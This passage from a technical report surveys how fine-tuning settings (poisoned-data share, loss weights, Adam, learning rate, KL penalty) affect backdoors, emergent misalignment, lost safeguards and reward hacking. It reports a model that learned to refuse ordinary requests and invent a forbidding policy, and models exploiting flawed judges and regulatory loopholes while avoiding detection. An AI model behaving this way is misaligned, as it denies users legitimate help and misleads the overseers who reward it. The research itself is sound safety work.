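No amount of clean data can raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500. The formula therefore implies that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. It also implies that unrelated clean data has no effect, since L stays at 0.03 when q = 0. Both match the German experiment.

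The researchers assume only that the behaviour rate rises with L, and the relationship may be far from proportional. At 5,000 clean examples L is already 0.63, but for one student trained on that mixture, the rate of answering Michael in German never exceeded 14%.

Measurements inside two Qwen students support the idea of divided credit. The researchers recorded the direction in which the German instruction moved the original model's activations, which is like a steering vector, and measured how far training had moved each student along it. The student trained only on 100,000 poisoned examples had moved 100 units on prompts from Michael and 51 on prompts from others. The student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples had moved 600 units for Michael and only about 29 for others. The instruction moved the original model by 736. Reducing the frequency of poisoned examples had therefore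 increased the magnitude of the shift, but only on prompts with the trigger.

The formula predicts the peak's location less well when the total is fixed. For a large dataset, L is highest when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% if q = 1. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q of about 0.18 to 0.29, even though the clean and poisoned examples came from the same task. This mismatch alone is weak evidence against the formula, because a few noisy runs couldn't detect the predicted difference: with 30,000 examples and q = 1, L is 0.81 at a 30% share and 0.83 at 50%. The bird experiment is harder to reconcile with the formula. Gemma's persona rate peaked at shares of 8% and 15%, which would require a q of at most about 0.03, even though the clean and poisoned examples all answered the same kind of request.

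Other results contradict the formula. With no clean data, it caps L at a/(a + c), or 0.03, but Gemma's highest rate of German answers averaged 26% after training on 50,000 poisoned examples alone and 100% after training on 200,000. The formula also implies that adding both poisoned and clean data always strengthens the effect. But with a misaligned teacher, the student was misaligned 70% of the time after training on 100,000 examples, about 4,700 of them poisoned, and only 26% of the time after training on three times as many, half of them poisoned.

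The model also leaves out batches and the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. In the German experiment with Gemma, replacing the usual optimiser, AdamW, with plain gradient descent reduced the rate to zero at all three learning rates tested. The formula therefore helps explain why contrast between the examples can matter, but a developer couldn't use it to choose a safe mixture.

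### What the fraction can predict

The poisoned share can predict the effect across runs that differ in little else. With 100,000 clean number lists and batches of 128, the rate of German answers in Qwen rose with every increase in the number, and therefore the share, of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoned share | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
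| 650 | 0.6% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

A developer could use these measurements to make a reasonable guess about 1,000 poisoned examples, but the guess would not carry over to a dataset of another size. When 2.5% of the training examples were poisoned, Gemma never answered in German after training on 30,000 examples (750 poisoned), but did so 92% of the time in the one run with 100,000 (2,500 poisoned). The number of poisoned examples isn't enough to predict the rate either, since 5,000 of them gave Qwen a rate of 0% or 72% depending on the clean data. The near-constant figure of 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found in pretraining is therefore not a general rule for fine-tuning.

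Batch size also matters. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, Qwen didn't learn the behaviour in batches of 16, 32 or 64, although smaller batches meant more training steps. It learned the behaviour in one of three runs with batches of 128, and two of three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%. When poisoned examples are scarce, the effect seems to need about one per batch, so too much clean data can weaken it again. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. One per batch isn't a strict minimum, because 1,500 poisoned examples still worked at an average of only about half of one per batch.

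The evidence that dilution can hide an effect is stronger than the evidence that it can strengthen one. Hidden misalignment appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with several kinds of bad data. Apart from the digit classifier, the strengthening experiments used two small language models and datasets the researchers had built. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, it still learned to answer in German, but six of nine runs later lost the behaviour completely.

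*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. The modest misalignment rates in an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore understate the risk in a larger one, but nobody has shown that diluting the bad data strengthens its effect in larger models.

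A low proportion of poisoned examples is weak evidence of safety if those examples have a feature in common that the clean ones lack. Testing the poisoned examples alone isn't enough either, because the rate was zero when all the data was poisoned but 58.7% when 30% was. The proportion becomes informative once the developer has measured the effect of the actual mixture, at its full size and the batch size used in training, on prompts with and without the distinguishing feature.

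## Showing an example more often or giving it more weight

A developer who wants a training example to count for more can show it ten times as often or multiply its loss by ten. On average, both changes give the example ten times as much influence. They are exactly equivalent only if every training step uses the whole dataset. In ordinary training, with small batches and an optimiser such as Adam, the extra weight can have anything from its full effect to almost none.

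### Ten copies or ten times the weight

Each training step moves the model's parameters (its internal weights) against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses the gradient from the whole dataset. Suppose the gradients of 99 ordinary examples add up to G, and one special example has gradient g. The total is G + 10g whether the dataset contains ten copies of the special example or one copy whose loss is multiplied by ten. Two models that start out identical, one trained each way, therefore take the same first step. They are still identical after it, so the same argument applies to every later step and they never diverge.

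If the software averages the loss, it divides by 109 when the example is repeated and by 100 when it is weighted. The steps then point in the same direction but differ in length by 9%, which a small change in the learning rate corrects. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove the general result for several data sources in *Upsample or Upweight?*. Under full-batch gradient descent, sampling a source with probability p instead of its natural share s is equivalent to multiplying its loss by p/s.

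Small batches break the equivalence. Suppose each step uses one random example, which is the special one with probability f, and let w be the weight on its loss. If its gradient has size 1, it contributes w to a step with probability f and nothing otherwise. The average contribution is fw, and the variance is

f·w² − (fw)² = (fw)²(1 − f)/f

If an example's frequency f times its weight w is held at 0.1, the variance of its contribution is 0.09 when f = 0.1 and w = 1, but 0.99 when f = 0.01 and w = 10. The variance is eleven times as large when the example is rare and heavily weighted. Larger batches reduce both variances by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

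A large weight can also make a step overshoot. Suppose the loss is quadratic and each ordinary step removes 30% of the remaining error. Ten steps leave 3% of the error. A single step ten times as long moves the parameter by three times the error, so it ends up on the other side of the target, twice as far away as it started. If each ordinary step removes only 10%, ten steps leave 35% of the error and the single long step removes all of it. Depending on the learning rate, one step with ten times the weight can therefore leave the parameter closer to the target than ten ordinary steps would, or further from it.

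### Early comparisons

*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) showed that this instability can determine where training ends up. Its example has one parameter and a loss with two valleys, a deep one at 1 and a shallower one at −1. The deep valley belongs to a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data. Resampling corrects this underrepresentation by drawing from the group 60% of the time, while reweighting corrects it by multiplying the group's loss by six.

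At a learning rate of 0.5, a resampled run that started at 2.0 stayed near the correct valley. A reweighted run started at 1.1, almost at the bottom of that valley, but ended in the wrong one after a few steps. This follows from An and colleagues' stability conditions, which simplify to a maximum learning rate of 2 for resampling and 2/w for reweighting (simplification derived here). With w = 6, the correct valley is stable only up to a learning rate of 0.33. The other group has a weight of 0.44, so the wrong valley is stable up to 4.5. In this example, a developer who multiplies a weight by six must divide the learning rate by six to keep the same margin of safety.

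These proofs cover plain stochastic gradient descent on very simple losses. Li and colleagues later compared the two methods on machine translation. They combined English–Romanian, which had 600,000 sentence pairs, with either English–French or English–Czech, which each had at least 40 million. Their highest sampling setting raised Romanian's share of the French mixture from 1.5% to about 30%, so the model trained on each Romanian pair roughly 20 times as often.

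Upsampling Romanian reduced the loss on unseen text faster than giving it the equivalent loss weight at every setting. In the Czech experiment, the gradient's size varied less between batches with upsampling (a variance of 0.62) than with upweighting (2.25). Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss.

Faster learning came with a higher risk of overfitting. When Li and colleagues upsampled Romanian heavily alongside French, the model began to overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. To prevent this, they upsampled heavily in the first half of training and returned to natural proportions in the second. In a larger translation test, this raised the average score for low-resource languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and lowered it for high-resource languages by 0.2 points, compared with using natural proportions throughout.

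Li and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to variance. But they trained with Adam, which can weaken the effect of a loss weight even without noise.

### Adam and the loss weight

Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's recent gradients, m, and of their squares, v, and moves the parameter by ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. A large gradient therefore doesn't automatically produce a large step.

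Consider a parameter whose gradient comes entirely from rare examples. At each step, the gradient is wg with probability f and zero otherwise. Then

average of m = f·w·g

average of v = f·w²·g²

typical step ≈ η·f·w·g / (√f·w·g) = η√f

The weight w cancels, so multiplying the example's loss by ten doesn't change the average step. Making the example ten times as frequent makes the average step 3.2 times as long. The two settings with fw = 0.1 now differ even in their average step, which is 0.32η when f = 0.1 and 0.1η when f = 0.01.

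This report's derivation assumes that g stays constant, the weight w is fixed from the start, and v averages over many appearances of the example. With Adam's usual settings, v covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. If the example appears less than once in that span, the weight still cancels, but the average movement becomes proportional to f.

Batches change the result too. With B examples per batch, the same reasoning gives a step of

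η / √(1 + (1 − f)/(fB))

For batches of 128, this is 0.34η when special examples make up 0.1% of the data, 0.75η at 1%, and 0.97η at 10%. Once most batches contain a special example, showing these examples more often has little further effect on these parameters.

If ordinary examples dominate v instead, the rare examples barely affect the divisor, so the step is proportional to fw and the weight has its full effect. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related result for a mixture of data sources with different loss weights. Adam cancelled the overall size of the gradient, but the sources with the largest weights still dominated training. In a language model, rare and common examples share most parameters, so a tenfold weight probably has an effect between these extremes.

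When the weight is introduced also matters. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves that multiplying every gradient in a run by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged, assuming that the software doesn't clip large gradients and that a small constant in Adam's divisor is negligible. A factor introduced partway through does change the steps until v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, catches up. According to the paper's formula, with usual settings, a tenfold increase in a steady gradient after a long run makes steps 5.2 times as long as before after 20 steps, 3.1 times after 100 and 1.25 times after 1,000. A short fine-tuning run could end before the effect fades.

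### Evidence on frequency under Adam

No experiment seems to have tested the square-root rule by varying f and w separately. The closest is in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026), which studies how models learn the probabilities of rare tokens. Training raises a token's probability by a large amount when the token appears in the text and lowers it by a small amount at every other step. Under plain gradient descent, these changes balance when the predicted probability matches the token's true frequency.

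Adam and RMSProp (a similar optimiser without the running average m) upset this balance. The divisor √v is largest just after the token appears, which shrinks the upward push. It then decays, which makes the downward pushes larger. Kar solved the case of RMSProp with a token that appears at regular intervals. The predicted probability settles at 77% of the true frequency if the interval equals the optimiser's memory, and at 3% if the interval is ten times as long. Changing the learning rate doesn't change where it settles.

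Simulations with regular intervals matched the formula closely, but random arrivals made the error larger. When the average gap was about five times the optimiser's memory, the formula predicted 22% of the true frequency and the simulation gave about 3%. Kar's results support the mechanism behind the derivation because they show that a token's frequency affects how Adam scales its gradients. However, they don't test whether w cancels, and a rare token's gradient isn't zero between appearances.

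Other experiments show that frequency still matters with adaptive optimisers. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) trained five image classifiers with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The minority group needed 220% to 465% extra training to catch up at the strongest imbalance tested, and 169% to 219% at the mildest. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) tested importance sampling, which shows some examples more often and lowers their weights to keep the expected gradient the same. With Adam, one version beat uniform sampling on every dataset, so the split between frequency and weight can matter even when their product is fixed.

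A record of loss weights is therefore hard to interpret without the optimiser, its settings and the batch size.

### Learning rate and forgetting

Adam multiplies the step by the learning rate after dividing by √v, so the division doesn't cancel the learning rate. Because the learning rate applies to every example alike, a developer can use it to control how far fine-tuning changes the whole model, including abilities and safeguards that the new data doesn't cover.

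*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compared fine-tuning runs that produced similar gains on a new task but very different amounts of forgetting. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three runs. For Llama, but not for Qwen, the earlier abilities include resistance to harmful requests.

| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Earlier abilities |
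|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, using software tools | 0.00005 | 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, using software tools | 0.00001 | 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |

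The general-knowledge runs directly compare many small steps with a few large ones. Over the same data, the run with a batch size of 16 took eight times as many steps as the run with a batch size of 128, each at a fifth of the learning rate. The sum of its learning rates was therefore 1.6 times as high. By this measure it involved more total movement, but it caused no forgetting.

Because the learning rate and batch size changed together in these pairs, Joshi and colleagues also varied them separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions, using seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 and three batch sizes. Raising the learning rate improved performance on the new task up to a point, but also increased forgetting. At learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, the smallest batches generally improved performance at least as much as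 larger ones, without more forgetting.

On the chemistry questions, choosing the settings by performance on the new task alone increased the gain by 2.2 points but also increased the loss of earlier abilities by 7.1 points. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests with free-form answers, including two safety tests, fell by 20 to 49 points on average. Multiple-choice scores fell by only 3 to 8 points, so a developer who relied on them would miss most of the damage. Neither the training loss nor the distance the parameters had moved was a clear warning sign.

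Higher learning rates also cause more forgetting when models have learned the new data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of constant learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained with higher rates did worse on six general tests, and their activations had changed more.

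The researchers explain this by measuring what happens along individual steps. Lengthening a step changes the activations roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length reduces the loss by less. To reach the same loss, large steps therefore change the activations more than small ones do. This fits Joshi and colleagues' results, though it doesn't show which changes in the activations cause a model to lose a particular safeguard.

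### Learning rate and misalignment

Lower learning rates can also reduce emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cutting the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment caused by insecure code, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. The comparison covers only two learning rates, so it doesn't show how misalignment changes between them.

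The same study saved copies of its open models during training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe copy had learned at least 90% of the task. Stopping early works because the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned, and a low learning rate may work for the same reason.

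How the learning rate varies during training seems to matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some lowering the rate steadily and others raising and lowering it in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better but was also better aligned. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest difference in alignment within such a pair was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. With just 24 questions it was 16 to 17 points, which they attribute to the small sample.

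In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, so a developer might be able to predict misalignment from the loss, whatever the schedule. Rofin and colleagues found that the learning rate matters even at equal loss, which seems to conflict with this result, but they measured the decline of general abilities rather than emergent misalignment. General abilities are absent from the fine-tuning data, so losing them is a side effect of large steps, whereas emergent misalignment comes from what the model learns from the bad examples. Zhang and colleagues also tested a narrower range of peak learning rates in their schedule experiments.

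Harmless data can weaken safeguards too. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) fine-tuned models on benign examples selected for their effect on safety. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 0.00005. Above that level, small reductions in the learning rate would therefore do little to restore safety.

### The fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why training on harmless data can damage safety slowly at first and then quickly. It has three conditions:

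1. Safety depends mainly on a small number of directions in the space of the model's parameters, and the loss of safety rises steeply along them.
2. The first fine-tuning steps are almost at right angles to those directions, so they do little harm.
3. The fine-tuning loss is curved in a way that bends the path towards those directions as training continues.

The bending acts like a constant acceleration, moving the model along the sensitive directions by a distance proportional to t², where t is training time. Near a well-aligned starting point, the loss of safety is proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. Doubling t then multiplies the minimum loss of safety by 16. If the fine-tuning data pushes along the sensitive directions from the start, condition 2 fails and the loss of safety grows with t².

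A fourth-power curve is smooth but can look like a threshold. Halfway to any given point, only 6% of the damage at that point has occurred. If a safety test can't detect less than 5% of the final damage, it will show nothing for the first 47% of the time.

The theory treats training as a continuous flow, in which t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps should then make no difference. Joshi and colleagues' general-knowledge runs count against using the law this way. The run that forgot nothing had a t 1.6 times as large as the other run's, so a fourth-power law would predict 6.6 times as much damage. The comparison isn't a strict test, because those runs used AdamW and probably went beyond the early period that the proof covers. But it suggests that the size of each step matters in ways a continuous flow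 leaves out.

Springer and colleagues also didn't measure the fourth power in their experiments. They confirmed that safety is concentrated in a few directions and calculated how far different fine-tuning runs had moved two small models along them. When they trained all the parameters, this measure mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones, but it didn't separate them clearly with LoRA adapters. Measuring the curvature in condition 3 would have taken too much computation, so their claim that damage is inevitable depends on a condition they haven't checked in a real model.

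### Whether the learning rate has a threshold

Some measurements appear to show safety falling more abruptly than a smooth power law would predict. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 benign examples and tracked how far its parameters moved in a direction associated with harmful behaviour. The parameters moved quickly from 0 to 6 units, while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. They then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.0. If damage grew with the square of the distance, a four-point drop would have required a total movement of about 12 units. The researchers suggest that the model stays safe within a limited region and quickly becomes less safe outside it. However, the safety score came from a reward model, and its scale may not match the measure of damage in Springer and colleagues' theory.

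Rao and colleagues looked for a sudden internal change that would mark the start of emergent misalignment and found none that appeared consistently. Changes in the adapter weights and gradients sometimes coincided with changes in behaviour, but often didn't.

Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness of the loss, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the current parameters. An and colleagues' limit of 2/w has the same form because a loss weight multiplies the curvature. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved the sharpness rule for language models trained with adaptive optimisers. They also found evidence that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining leaves a model sharper and more prone to forgetting. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore be too high for another with the same architecture.

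In the available sweeps, changing the learning rate appears to change forgetting continuously, but steeply over part of the range. Seven learning rates are too few to distinguish a steep rise from a jump. Joshi and colleagues chose a loss of 2 points as the cut-off for mild forgetting and 12 points for catastrophic forgetting. The range of learning rates between these cut-offs also depends on the training method. It was wider on all three tasks when the model learned from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that could see the example solution.

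A developer can still find a good setting without testing every combination. Joshi and colleagues propose a binary search that lowers the learning rate whenever earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points and raises it otherwise. On their existing results, the search needed to check 4 of the 21 combinations for each task. Settings were scored by the gain on the new task minus the loss of earlier abilities. The search found the best setting on two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best score on the third.

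## The KL penalty: a limit on total change

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model, but not how far the model can end up from where it started. In reinforcement learning, developers usually control that distance with the KL penalty, whose coefficient β is a magnitude setting. A larger β keeps the model closer to one the developer already knows, but in several experiments raising β did little to prevent bad behaviour. The KL penalty limits only the total change in a response, and the same total can come from slight changes to hundreds of tokens or large changes to a handful.

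### What the penalty charges for

For one prompt, the KL divergence of a trained model π from its reference model π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The sum covers every possible response y. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

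The best possible model has a simple form. If training makes response y slightly more likely, the average reward grows in proportion to r(y), the reward for y, and the penalty grows in proportion to β·(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1). At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would still help. So r(y) − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is a constant, and rearranging gives

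π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Only the ratio r/β appears in this formula. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the best model unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) used a penalty weight of 0.2 with one pair of language and reward models and 2 with another. They write the weight as 1/β, so a larger β in their notation means a weaker penalty.

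The table applies the formula to an invented case in which the reference model shows a behaviour in 5% of its responses. The reward is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for all others.

| β | Behaviour rate at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.99 |

The rate follows the S-curve from the theory of steering strength, with 1/β in place of α. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 15 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 29.

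The KL divergence in this case cannot exceed 3.0 nats, the natural logarithm of 20, even if the model shows the behaviour every time. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a model to always give a kind of response that its reference model gave once in 22,000 times. A model can therefore go from rarely showing a behaviour to always showing it, while the KL divergence still seems small.

### How the total divides among tokens

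The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence of a whole response is therefore the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses that the trained model writes. Some training software applies the penalty token by token. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that subtracts β times the logarithm of π/π_ref from the reward at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one.

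In a 400-token response, a total change of 10 nats can therefore come from changing 200 tokens (half of them) by 0.05 nats each or five tokens (1.25%) by 2 nats each. At β = 0.1, the penalty is one point of reward in both cases. A change of 0.05 nats can shift an even choice between two words to about 66% and 34%. A change of 2 nats can make the model always choose a word that it used to choose 13.5% of the time.

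In terms of frequency and magnitude, the total is

KL = n · p · d

where n is the number of tokens, p is the share of tokens that change and d is the average divergence at those tokens. The coefficient β puts a price on the product, so it fixes neither p nor d. For small pushes like those in steering, d grows with the square of the push. Halving the push at each token therefore leaves room for four times as many changed tokens at the same price.

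The reward largely determines how the total change is divided among tokens. If the reward depends only on whether an answer opens with an apology, the change can be concentrated in the first few words. If it depends on a polite tone throughout, the change will probably be spread over many tokens. Two developers who use the same β and measure the same KL divergence could therefore have changed their models in different ways.

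Averaging over prompts can also hide a concentrated change. If a model departs from its reference by 100 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the others, the average is only 0.1 nats. The penalty on that prompt is still based on the full 100 nats, so training will produce this change only if the reward there is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Whether a larger β is safer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the experiment that many later studies copy. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then trained a language model to score well on a proxy. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score closely followed the formula d(a − b·log d).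 Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants.

In that setup, raising the KL penalty worked much like ending training sooner. The distance from the reference model predicted the outcome well, and a larger β made the model stop at a smaller distance without improving the result at any given distance.

Liu, Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on scores from 0 to 9 given by a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, and checked the results with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. They tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. The models showed similar reward hacking at every weight, with high scores from the Qwen judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b.

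Some other value of β might still have worked. Under the plain objective, a gain of five points at β = 0.1 would offset the penalty for 50 nats of change, which is a great deal. Liu and colleagues' training method also rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers, so the actual trade-off was different, and the largest β they tried may still have been too small to matter.

The same study gives a reason to be cautious about gold scores. When trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring, the Llama model learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. The stronger judge gave these answers high scores. Liu and colleagues ran that experiment without a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented this behaviour.

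In April 2026, Ono and colleagues varied β while training Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts. Larger values kept the model closer to its reference, but it explored less, trying fewer new kinds of answer and missing some improvements. With β = 0.01, the model's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 16% to a peak of 56%, then fell to 21% by the end of training. At β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed.

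The gold score at β = 0.01 peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so if the 100 nats is the total for a summary, the average change was almost 2 nats per token. That would mean the model had already changed its word choices heavily by the time its summaries scored highest.

Ono and colleagues also compared ordinary training with a method that gives less weight to unreliable answers. For each answer, the method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before the answer's score switched from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse. The smaller this change, the less the answer counts, and for the least reliable answers the method reverses the update. With β at 0.01 in both cases, the final win rate was 60% with this method and 21% with ordinary training.

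At equal KL divergence, the reward model also agreed with the gold model more often under this method than under ordinary training. Two models can therefore differ in quality even when they are equally far from the same reference, and a limit on total distance can't distinguish between them. The method still needed the penalty, though, because its gold score also collapsed at β = 0.001.

### A penalty that removed a benefit

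A larger β can also make a model less accurate by preserving its old mistakes. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. An automatic checker rewarded the correct answer to each of 64 problems but also accepted one wrong answer. The model was small enough for the researchers to calculate the exact probability of every possible answer.

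Before reinforcement learning, an average of 13% of accepted answers were wrong. The formula for the optimum implies that this share can't change, because the checker rewards all accepted answers equally, so they keep their relative odds. In ordinary training the share did change, falling to about 2.5% when each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem.

Two effects push the share down. Ordinary training favours whichever accepted answer is already more likely, which is often the correct one. The problems also train the same weights, so when one problem accepts a wrong answer, the 63 problems that reject it push it down.

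Raising β to 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers back to its starting level, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. According to the formula, a model at the exact optimum would be right about 87% of the time even with a penalty close to zero, because 13% of its accepted answers would still be wrong. At β = 0.3, the formula gives an accuracy of about 82% when applied to the probabilities the researchers trained the starting model to match. Roughly 11 points of the loss therefore come from restoring the original mix of right and wrong answers, and the other 5 from keeping the model close to a reference model that often gave answers the checker rejects.

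In other conditions, restoring the old mix would have helped. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, training at a higher learning rate raised the wrong share by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach. A developer can't tell from β alone which case applies. The model is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so the experiment shows that a larger β can do harm, but not how often it does in large models.

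### Larger penalties within the reward

Developers can also try to discourage bad behaviour by making the reward harsher. Liu, Mou and colleagues tested this with simulated regulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026). They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans that would score well under them. A simulator run by another language model scored the plans. Qwen3-30B-A3B rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes without being told to look for them.

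The researchers then multiplied every negative term in the scoring rules by a factor between 0 and 20. A larger factor delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes the model eventually found stayed about the same.

One likely reason is that a good loophole triggers no penalties, so multiplying them by 20 leaves its score unchanged. In an environment based on airline tickets, the model planned to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and get off at the stopover. It advised travellers to take only hand luggage and not to link their frequent flyer accounts, which reduces the chance that the airline notices.

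The training method may also have weakened the effect of the larger penalties. It ranked the plans in each group and based much of the reward on the ranking. Once a penalty has moved a plan to the bottom of its group, making the penalty ten times larger can't move it lower. The flat result might not hold for a method that uses the raw scores.

In three of the environments, Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and other restraints on training. Without these restraints, the model found an average of 70% of the loopholes. The KL penalty made only a marginal difference. The most effective restraint, making the model's choice of words less random, reduced the average to 57%.

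### Where the penalty helps

The best evidence for the KL penalty comes from rewards that are easy to exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). A fixed rule checked the final answers in one set of runs, and a small language model judged them in the other. The table shows the share of test problems the models solved. Its last row is for gradient regularisation, an alternative that penalises large gradients instead of distance from the reference model.

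| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model could exploit flaws in the judge so heavily that it solved almost nothing. The penalty prevented this collapse. In runs with the smaller model, answers full of extra brackets and invented formatting tags won high scores from the judge. The rule-based check had far fewer flaws to exploit, and with that check the penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by 8 percentage points.

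This difference may explain why some developers, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while others have kept it to make training more stable. It also fits the results of Li and colleagues, since staying close to the reference model helps most when training would otherwise produce a worse model.

The penalty also helped in tests on general instructions, where the scores came from a reward model trained on another model's preferences. The 3B model's win rate was 44% without a penalty and 53% with one. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength for each method and stopped training early if performance fell. Both choices could explain why they found a benefit and Liu and colleagues' judge study did not.

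### Resetting the reference model

A developer can also keep β fixed and reset the reference, replacing it with the current model at regular intervals. The penalty then limits how much the model changes between resets rather than its distance from the original model. The interval between resets is a kind of frequency setting.

In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. After i stages, the total factor is exp(i·r/β), the same as for a single stage with coefficient β/i. Five stages at β = 0.1 should therefore produce the same model as one stage at β = 0.02.

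In summarising Reddit posts, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets gave Pythia 1B a higher gold score than any fixed β they tried. Its win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by the gold model, was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also raised the win rate from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but did not improve it for Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.0% and 82.5%).

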